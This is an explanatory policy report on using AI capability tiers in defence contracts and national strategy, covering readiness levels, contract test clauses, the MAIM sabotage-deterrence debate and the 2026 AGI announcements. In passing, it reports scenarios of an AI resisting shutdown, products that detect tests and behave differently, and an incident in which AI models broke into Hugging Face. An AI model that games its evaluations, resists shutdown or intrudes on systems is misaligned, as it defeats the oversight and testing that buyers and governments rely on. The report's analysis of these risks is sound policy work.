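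A model could also be in the right tier and still be unavailable for the job because the supplier and the government disagree about its use. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* (2026) recounts a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop working with the company, and the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has filed two lawsuits. The officer needs to settle the permitted uses with the supplier before the award.

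### Money for frontier models

The House's intelligence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would pay for wider access to frontier models. The House Intelligence Committee calls the increase in funding significant but gives no amount, and Federal News Network found no further details in the unclassified text.

This secrecy is normal. The government has disclosed its 2027 request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main civilian-led intelligence budget. But the Senate Intelligence Committee says it must keep the details of its own recommendations in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the House wants to spend $10 million or $1 billion on frontier models. The committee's summary doesn't define "frontier" either. If the classified text doesn't, an agency could spend the money on almost any recent model. A stated tier would give auditors a standard to check purchases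 against.

### Technology readiness levels

The Pentagon has long used a different scale, called technology readiness levels, to decide whether a weapon is ready for the next stage of a purchase. The levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principle, to 9, where the technology has worked in real missions. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions that resemble its intended use, and at level 7 it works in the real setting. NASA began developing the scale in the 1970s. The Pentagon adopted it after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended it in 1999.

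A programme office lists the new or newly applied technologies that its weapon depends on. Experts from outside the programme examine the test records and give each technology a level. They don't average the levels, so nine mature technologies can't make up for an immature engine.

The main gate comes before full engineering development, when spending rises steeply. Under a law enacted in January 2006, a senior official had to certify for each major weapon that its technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. GAO recommends level 7.

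GAO's 1999 report linked immature technology to higher costs and delays. The Army's Comanche helicopter programme had started with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs had since grown by 101 percent and its schedule by 120 percent. Jaguar's adaptive cruise control, which was at level 8 when the carmaker committed to it, had no cost growth or delay. In a 2006 assessment of major weapons, GAO found that research and development costs had risen by an average of 4.8 percent over the first full estimate in programmes that began with mature technology, and by 34.9 percent in the others.

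Immature technology may not explain the whole difference, because ambitious weapons tend to need new technology and their costs are also hard to estimate. Still, the difference is large enough to justify asking for evidence before committing the money.

An AI tier could copy much of this. The level describes performance in a particular setting, rests on test records, and matters most at one decision. Just as a radar that works on a ship does not automatically get the same level on a jet, a model that does well in a developer's test harness shouldn't automatically qualify for use in a depot.

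However, readiness differs from capability. A torch is at level 9, although it can do very little. A chatbot with millions of users might be at level 9 for drafting emails but at level 4 for ordering parts, if nobody has tried it on that task outside a laboratory. A new research model might be far more capable than the chatbot but less ready for either job. The depot needs to know both, though readiness is usually the better guide to the risk of delay. It also has to check readiness again after each update, because the supplier may have replaced the model that was tested.

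### When payment depends on AGI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-known example of a contract that used AGI as a trigger. Accounts of the deal differ on how it defined AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the definition from OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported another definition from a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

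The charter's definition and the financial one could give opposite answers. A brilliant system that OpenAI had to sell cheaply because of competition might meet the first but not the second, while a mediocre product with enormous sales might do the reverse. The financial definition at least uses a number, but until a model has earned $100 billion, its ability to do so is a forecast that depends on prices and rivals as much as on the model.

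The expert panel that the companies agreed on in October 2025 did not clarify the definition. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the companies said on 27 February 2026 that the definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the arrangement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. A person familiar with Microsoft's position, quoted in the Irish Times, said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

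The companies replaced a contested event with dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. This is only moderate evidence that an AGI clause can't work, because OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and Microsoft got something in return for agreeing. But both sides had excellent lawyers and access to the models, which a contracting officer at a depot would lack, and they still preferred a deal without the clause.

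### Two clauses for the same purchase

The depot could write its requirement in one sentence:

> The contractor shall supply a system that has achieved artificial general intelligence.

One bidder could cite the Google DeepMind scale, which rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI. Another could cite the definition in the U.S.-China Commission's 2024 proposal and argue that no product on the market meets it. The loser could protest to GAO, which also hears disputes about federal contracts. Even if everyone agreed that the winner had supplied AGI, the depot still wouldn't know whether the system could read a mechanic's abbreviations.

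A longer clause avoids the term:

> The system shall use the depot's software and the access listed in Annex A to prepare orders from 700 repair reports that the contractor has not seen. At least 679 orders shall be correct, as judged by two parts specialists, with a third deciding any disagreement. The cost per finished order, including staff time for checks and corrections, shall not exceed $3. The depot shall repeat the test with new reports every six months and before it uses any new model. If the system fails, the depot may return to the previous version, withhold payment or end the contract. A system in Tier 3 or above for cyber operations (version 2.1) requires the additional controls in Annex B.

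The figure of 679 is 97 percent of 700. Suppose the depot can tolerate errors in one order out of 20. If it set the pass mark at 95 percent, a system that was slightly too unreliable could pass by luck. A score of 97 percent on 700 reports has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 95.7 to 98.3 percent, so a pass is good evidence that the system meets the depot's need.

The cost limit covers checks and corrections as well as the supplier's fee. Suppose the supplier charges 40 cents an order, a clerk's check costs $1.50 and each mistake costs $20 to fix. At 97 percent accuracy, 100 orders cost $40 in fees, $150 in checks and $60 in corrections, or $2.50 an order. A rival that charges 10 cents but is right only 90 percent of the time would cost $10 in fees, $150 in checks and $200 in corrections, or $3.60 an order.

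In this clause the tier is a security condition and does not measure how well the system orders parts. The depot can accept a model with strong hacking skills, but only after it puts the extra controls in place.

The drawback is that marking the test takes about 233 hours if each specialist needs ten minutes per report, and the depot has to do it again every six months. That is reasonable for a contract worth millions but too much for one worth $50,000. Several depots could share a test. The functional leads under section 1533 would be well suited to write it, since when choosing them the secretary has to consider an organisation's ability to set assessment standards.

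Some purchases have no fixed list of tasks. A department that buys a general assistant for 100,000 employees, for example, can't write a test for every use. It makes more sense to require a minimum general tier, with separate trials for the offices where mistakes would do the most harm.

### When suppliers train to the test

A supplier that knows roughly what the 700 reports contain may train its model on similar ones. This can be legitimate, because the depot wants a system that has learned its forms and abbreviations, but it becomes a problem when the training raises the model's score without improving its work.

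The depot can detect this by comparing the model's results on practice reports with its results on fresh ones. A model that gets 98 percent of the practice reports right but only 88 percent of the fresh ones has probably learned the practice set too closely. Reports written after the supplier delivered the model are especially useful, since the model can't have trained on them. The depot should run the final test on its own computers where possible, because otherwise the supplier could keep a copy of the questions for next time.

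Even a secret test fails if the product can recognise it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found that the cars emitted more on the road. The depot could similarly check a random sample of real orders each month and base part of the payment on the results.

A supplier that wants to avoid the controls in Annex B has the opposite incentive, so the government should run the hacking test itself.

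### When the product changes

Unlike a lorry, an online AI service may be running a new model under the same name a month after delivery. Trump's memorandum asks agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that US forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define "materially". The depot could define it to cover any new weights, any new tool, and any other change that might move the system to a different tier or lower its accuracy on the job.

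The contract could require 60 days' notice before the supplier changes the model, and let the depot run both versions on the same reports. It could also keep the old version available for a year and allow urgent security fixes immediately, with testing afterwards. If the supplier agrees, the depot could host its own copy, which the supplier can't alter remotely. Banning updates altogether would be a mistake, because old models keep their flaws and suppliers eventually stop supporting them.

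Suppose the old model gets 684 of the 700 reports right and the new one 677, two short of the pass mark. The old model alone is right on 19 reports, and the new one alone on 12. Chance could easily produce that split, so the test doesn't show that the update is worse. The depot might reasonably test the update on a second set of reports before refusing it. But the contract should fix the number of extra attempts in advance, or the supplier will keep asking for another until the update passes.

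Retesting also has to be fast. If suppliers release a better model every few months and approval takes nine months, staff will always work with an old one. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* (2026) describes the bill's proposed framework for approving and deploying AI models more quickly on the Pentagon's shared platforms. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could reveal faults that appear only after a contract is awarded. The bill's prospects were uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), partly because Congress hadn't agreed on total defence spending.

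U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025) already requires the head of each intelligence agency to track how well its AI works, including systems it has bought. It also calls for model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and favour products that work with those of other suppliers. These terms make it easier to replace a supplier whose update has failed the test, provided the agency has kept its own test reports and records of earlier results.

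## Using tiers in strategy, and the case against them

A government must start most of its preparations before the system it is worried about exists, so its planners don't have the remedy of a depot that buys a faulty model and can stop paying for it.

The clearest attempt to use AGI levels in this kind of planning is *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the US president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in January 2025. The memo cites Google DeepMind's levels and predicts that "the next level of AGI" will arrive that year. It argues that because AI progresses in levels, one can infer which country is better placed for AGI by starting from the current level and comparing national strengths.

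| Comparison | What the memo reports | Connection to a system's level |
|---|---|---|
| Models | China's DeepSeek-V3 reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o | Close, but it ranks two models without grading either |
| Private investment in 2023 | Almost nine times as much in the United States as in China | Pays for attempts that may fail |
| Patents and publications | American output could start to slip | Weak, since a secretive laboratory publishes less |
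| National programmes | China has at least two that openly aim at AGI, while the United States has none named for it | Shows intention |
| Electricity in 2022 | About 8,950 terawatt-hours in China and 4,439 in the United States | Limits how much computing a country could run |
| Data centres | Half of the world's hyperscale (very large) centres are in the United States | Helps a country train and run models |

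Most of these figures describe countries, not the AI systems that the levels apply to. The comparison of models comes closest to measuring a level, but in early 2025 DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were probably both still Emerging AGI, the lowest grade of AI on the ladder, so they would have had the same rating.

The memo's own evidence suggests that investment figures are a poor substitute for testing. American investors spent far more than Chinese ones, yet a Chinese start-up reportedly overtook one of OpenAI's main models. The memo also expects American patents and publications to decline because large companies are becoming more secretive, so an analyst who counted them might conclude that the United States was falling behind just when its laboratories had made a discovery they wanted to keep secret.

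National electricity totals are also less informative than they look. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent of US electricity generation in 2022, so either country could power several. A planner would learn more from knowing how soon the local grid could deliver a gigawatt to a particular site.

These figures may still help forecast which country will reach the next level first. A planner using the ladder properly would test the best available model from each country on the same tasks, assign each model a level, and then use investment and electricity to estimate how soon that level might change. The memo gives neither country a level. It compares them "across three levels of analysis", which are headings for technology, ambition and infrastructure that a hurried reader could mistake for capability levels.

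The memo's recommendations do not depend on a level either. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants several national AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and a six-month steering committee that reports to the president. It also wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that another country has turned into weapons against the United States. The recommendations do not specify what a foreign system must be able to do before the United States attacks it.

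### Five problems and several warnings

In his Senate testimony, Mitre offered a list of five problems that AGI might cause, and suggested using it to judge the next National Defense Strategy:

- One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind.
- AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring forces that search over forces that hide, or decentralised command over centralised.
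- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- A system might act independently of its makers, and in the extreme resist attempts to turn it off.
- The race to build AGI might itself cause a conflict, because states will act on what they believe about a rival's progress.

A single AGI tier would give poor warning of most of these. An AI that mentors amateurs needs to explain laboratory work well, but it need not be able to work alone for a week. Whether AI changes what wins wars depends on how armies use it, so the first signs may appear in military exercises rather than in model tests. The race could become dangerous before any system enters the tier.

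Preparing for one problem can also make another worse. A government that fears a foreign wonder weapon may speed up its own programme and hide the results. It would then have less time to check whether its systems obey instructions, and its rivals would be unsure how far it had got. Mitre therefore urged the government to plan for a wide range of events, including a loss of control as well as a Chinese lead.

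### Deterrence and the misread threshold

The last of Mitre's problems is hardest to avoid when a government plans to attack a rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side expected a nuclear attack to bring a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

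The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence could give its owner overwhelming power. Rivals who expected this would have a strong reason to stop its development, first through covert sabotage and then, if necessary, through open cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. If every state knew that its rivals would do this, none would gain much by trying to build superintelligence.

MAIM depends on a threshold because rivals have to recognise a dangerous project while they can still stop it. If they wait until a system meets the definition of superintelligence, its owner might already be able to resist any attack. But an earlier threshold makes a dangerous project harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial research.

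AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge how close China is to superintelligence. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing scheme, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage the scheme. China might then retaliate. The United States might also watch the chips closely but miss a new model design that let a Chinese laboratory reach superintelligence with far fewer of them. The commentary cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose developers partly credited better algorithms for its low cost, as a sign that the second mistake is plausible.

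More spying would help only up to a point. Work may be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than an agency can confirm it. Spies who learn how close a rival is may also learn how to copy its methods, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that expects sabotage has another reason to understate its progress, which makes its public statements less useful for judging the threat.

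A fairly accurate agency could still raise many false alarms. Suppose it watches 20 foreign projects, one of which has crossed the threshold. It recognises a real crossing 90 percent of the time and wrongly reports a crossing for 10 percent of the other projects. On average it will report 0.9 real crossings and 1.9 false ones, so a government that sabotaged every reported project would attack about two that had not crossed the threshold for every one that had.

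Other critics have raised similar doubts. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers can identify the critical point before superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat may be a missile strike.

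Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. In their view, states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone proposed, so the useful question is how to make the situation more stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests measures including better communication between rivals, data centres far from cities, and methods for distinguishing dangerous projects from consumer services.

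This is a reasonable defence of studying deterrence, but it doesn't supply the missing threshold. AI Frontiers calls for clear thresholds for action, and a shared tier might help. For example, two governments could agree that a system able to do most AI research without people requires immediate talks and an inspection. Each would then know which projects alarm the other. But a dishonest government would also learn exactly what to hide and how far it could go without breaking the rules, so inspectors would have to look for projects just below the threshold.

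Making the same tier an automatic trigger for sabotage would be much more dangerous. The assessor would be an outsider, often without access to the model, and even testers with full access have disagreed about which level a system belongs in. Evidence that a system has entered a tier could be strong enough to start a conversation but too weak to justify an attack.

### How likely is likely enough?

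A planner can choose how much evidence to require by comparing the cost of an action with the loss it would prevent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that preparing for a dangerous AI system costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 8 if the system appeared. The preparation is worth taking when

probability × 8 > 1,

which means when the probability is above 12.5 percent. At 10 percent, the expected saving is only 0.8 units, less than the preparation costs. At 20 percent it is 1.6, so the planner should go ahead even though the system will probably not appear.

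Tiers are useful here because a system reaching one tier can change the probability that a system will reach the next. Suppose the planner thinks there is an 8 percent chance that a Tier 3 hacking system will appear within two years. A laboratory then produces a Tier 2 system, and the planner raises the estimate to 20 percent. The estimate is now above the 12.5 percent threshold at which preparation is worthwhile, although the Tier 2 system itself may be harmless.

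Different actions need different amounts of evidence. The figures below are also invented, and the cost of sabotage includes possible retaliation.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted if the threat is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a contingency plan | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Improve security at laboratories and power companies | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Pause the most advanced domestic training | 6 | 12 | 50% |
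| Sabotage a foreign project | 30 | 40 | 75% |

With an estimate of 20 percent, the planner would write the plan and improve security but leave domestic training and the foreign project alone. Using the estimate to choose among specific responses is better than arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough to "respond to AGI", because some responses need stronger evidence than others.

The method will produce many false alarms, and the planner should tell ministers so beforehand. Suppose the probability is 20 percent on each of ten separate occasions. Improving security every time costs 10 units in total, while doing nothing leads, on average, to two losses of 8 units each, or 16 in total. Preparation is cheaper, but in about eight of the ten cases nothing happens and the money looks wasted. A minister who judges the planner by the number of correct predictions may cancel the programme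 after the third or fourth false alarm.

The opposite mistake, ignoring such warnings, is harder to notice because a government that ignores ten of them will usually suffer no loss the first few times. By the time it does, ministers may have come to see doing nothing as sensible policy.

The estimated size of the loss is the weakest part of the calculation, because no government has experienced the event. If the preparation would avert a loss of only 4 units, the planner needs a probability above 25 percent, so the estimate of 20 percent no longer justifies it. Someone who wants to spend the money can therefore justify the spending by making the loss look larger. The planner should publish the range of losses considered, or at least show it to an independent reviewer, and check whether the decision changes within that range.

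Timing matters as well. If better security takes 18 months to install and Tier 3 usually follows Tier 2 by a year, a government that waits for Tier 2 will be six months late. It needs either an earlier trigger or a way to do some of the slow work in advance, such as training security staff. An instruction that links the tier to an action might read:

> When the testing institute places a domestic model in Tier 2 for cyber operations (version 2.1), the security minister shall decide within 14 days whether to start the laboratory protection plan. The ministry shall keep the plan and its budget ready and review this instruction every six months.

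The minister has to make a decision but can still decide not to act, so Sarma and colleagues' objection to automatic trip wires has less force here.

### The argument for dropping AGI

Some critics think that planning around AGI is a mistake, however carefully officials do it. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, welcomes the fact that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan didn't mention AGI. It calls AGI an "arbitrary term" with no clear definition and argues that the government should pay more attention to deploying existing AI on the basis of evidence. It adds that companies' dramatic predictions bring them more users, data and revenue.

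The criticism of the term "AGI" is fair, and a planner could delete it from every tier. But they would still need to know when to protect a laboratory or warn a power company, and a policy for deploying today's products doesn't cover that. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, another CNAS commentary called the incident a "warning shot" that Washington must not ignore. Officials could respond without deciding whether the models were AGI, but they would need a way to recognise dangerous abilities.

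Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a more detailed objection in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They wrote it in 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had led some commentators to say that AGI was already here. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone because everyone could see that it worked and because it had immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither property, and that policymakers would have no reason to do anything differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

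Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three types and find a fault in each. Definitions based on economic effects depend on conditions outside the system as well as on its capabilities. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, so laboratory tests can't settle the question. Definitions based on humanlike understanding refer to something inside the system that researchers don't know how to observe. Definitions based on test scores are practical, but they encourage developers to build models that pass the tests without being useful elsewhere.

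Capability is what a system can do, while power depends on the access people give it. A very capable model with no connection to the outside world may do less damage than a mediocre one with control of a bank's payments. A planner who watches only capability could therefore miss when a system becomes dangerous.

These objections are strong against a tier called "AGI" and against using a general grade for many purposes, but weaker against tiers for particular skills. A test of whether a model can break into well-defended software measures something important, even if it doesn't measure ability in medicine or humanlike understanding. The distinction between capability and power is a good reason to use such a test, because an official who knows what a model can do can better decide what access it should have.

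Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments need early warning of recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI could speed up its own development without limit, because data, computing costs and people's research habits would slow it, but they accept that they could be wrong. They object that definitions of AGI don't measure this ability. A system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse. A tier for automated AI research would address this objection.

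### First to invent or first to use

The other main objection is that strategists pay too much attention to who builds the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They thought Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and that knowledge spread too quickly for either country to keep a long lead. In their view, the United States' advantage came from its greater use of digital systems and cloud computing and its better workforce training.

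Mitre partly agrees. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he told the Senate that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more to military power than inventing it. For example, if Country A builds a system first but takes six years to spread it through its armed forces, and Country B builds one a year later but needs only three years, B finishes two years before A.

The result could be different for a cyber attack, which may need only one team. Country A's team could use the new system at once, and in the year before B had anything similar, the team might find flaws in B's power grid that B's engineers could not. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in a week-long crisis, though it may matter little to economic growth over several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay does not analyse military AI, so their argument doesn't settle this case.

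A national strategy should measure adoption separately from capability. For the armed forces, this could mean recording how many units use an AI system in exercises and whether they perform better with it. Planners could use these figures to decide where to spend money on training, and the capability tiers to decide when to prepare for an attack. If the two were combined into a single score, a country with excellent models and an army that doesn't use them might rank in the middle and wrongly appear safe.

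### Two announcements in September 2026

OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September 2026 tested some of these arguments. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra qualified as AGI. He also cited a US government review, which is voluntary and does not clear models for release. Over the following weekend, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In the post, reproduced in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and announced that another 400,000 were coming online.

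Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus offered a ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of its points. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company sells AI chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang had made the same claim before and had recently described the term AGI as effectively meaningless.

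Brockman's own position was unclear. Resharing Huang's post, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people thought the first AGI was "this model, the last one, or the next one". Under a hypothetical law requiring companies to notify the government within 30 days of building AGI, OpenAI might already have missed the deadline if the previous model was AGI, but would have had nothing to report if the first AGI was the next one.

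So far, the episode supports the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that companies would have enormous incentives to declare some model AGI, and that the declaration would give policymakers nothing to act on. An official who read both posts would have learned almost nothing about what Astra could do and had no better idea whether to protect a hospital's computers.

But OpenAI's designation of the same model as Critical for cybersecurity was much more useful, because it referred to stated abilities. OpenAI had warned of it in August, so a planner with a tier for hacking would have had almost four weeks' notice before the release. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no capability threshold has particular significance. However, OpenAI's limits on access fit their advice to control a system's power as its capability grows.

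Someone could turn Marcus's list into tiers by counting the points a model satisfies. Astra would then be near the bottom, even though it would be in the top tier for hacking. Both placements could be accurate, but a planner who relied on the low one to decide how to protect banks would make a serious mistake.

Loose claims could also do harm abroad. Mitre warned that perceptions of a rival's capability could matter as much as the capability itself. A foreign government that believed in preventive sabotage would have to decide whether Brockman and Huang were describing a real breakthrough or promoting a product. It might well guess correctly, but published test results would make a mistake less likely, and the United States would gain from publishing some.

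### What the Super Intelligence Force is reviewing

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body that could in principle set national capability tiers. It coordinates the federal government's work on AI, which the administration now calls Super Intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

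The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them, which makes the report due on about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the Force is also expected to examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*.

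At its first meeting, in October, the Force chose to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to the White House account carried by NDTV. It will ask the president's council of science advisers to evaluate these and other concerns. It also plans to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways users get around a model's safeguards). Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

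The Force does not seem to have set any capability grades. Its three areas of concern resemble the dimensions a security ladder would need, but it has announced no tests or thresholds for them. This gap matters more because "SI" is so broad that an "SI-enabled threat" could be a new biological weapon or a fraud that uses ordinary prediction software.

Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton oversees those agencies, so he is well placed to arrange tests. However, he has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official worried mainly about losing a race may be reluctant to adopt a tier that could slow an American company. Having someone else assign the tiers would reduce that conflict.

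Breach reports are useful, but they usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The Force could also ask laboratories to notify it when an unfinished model approaches a stated threshold, much as OpenAI did publicly with Astra in August. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now has its own task force, which works with Clayton. The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress a day before the Force's deadline. Unless these bodies agree on a scale, a laboratory could send all three the same warning and get three different assessments of how serious it is.
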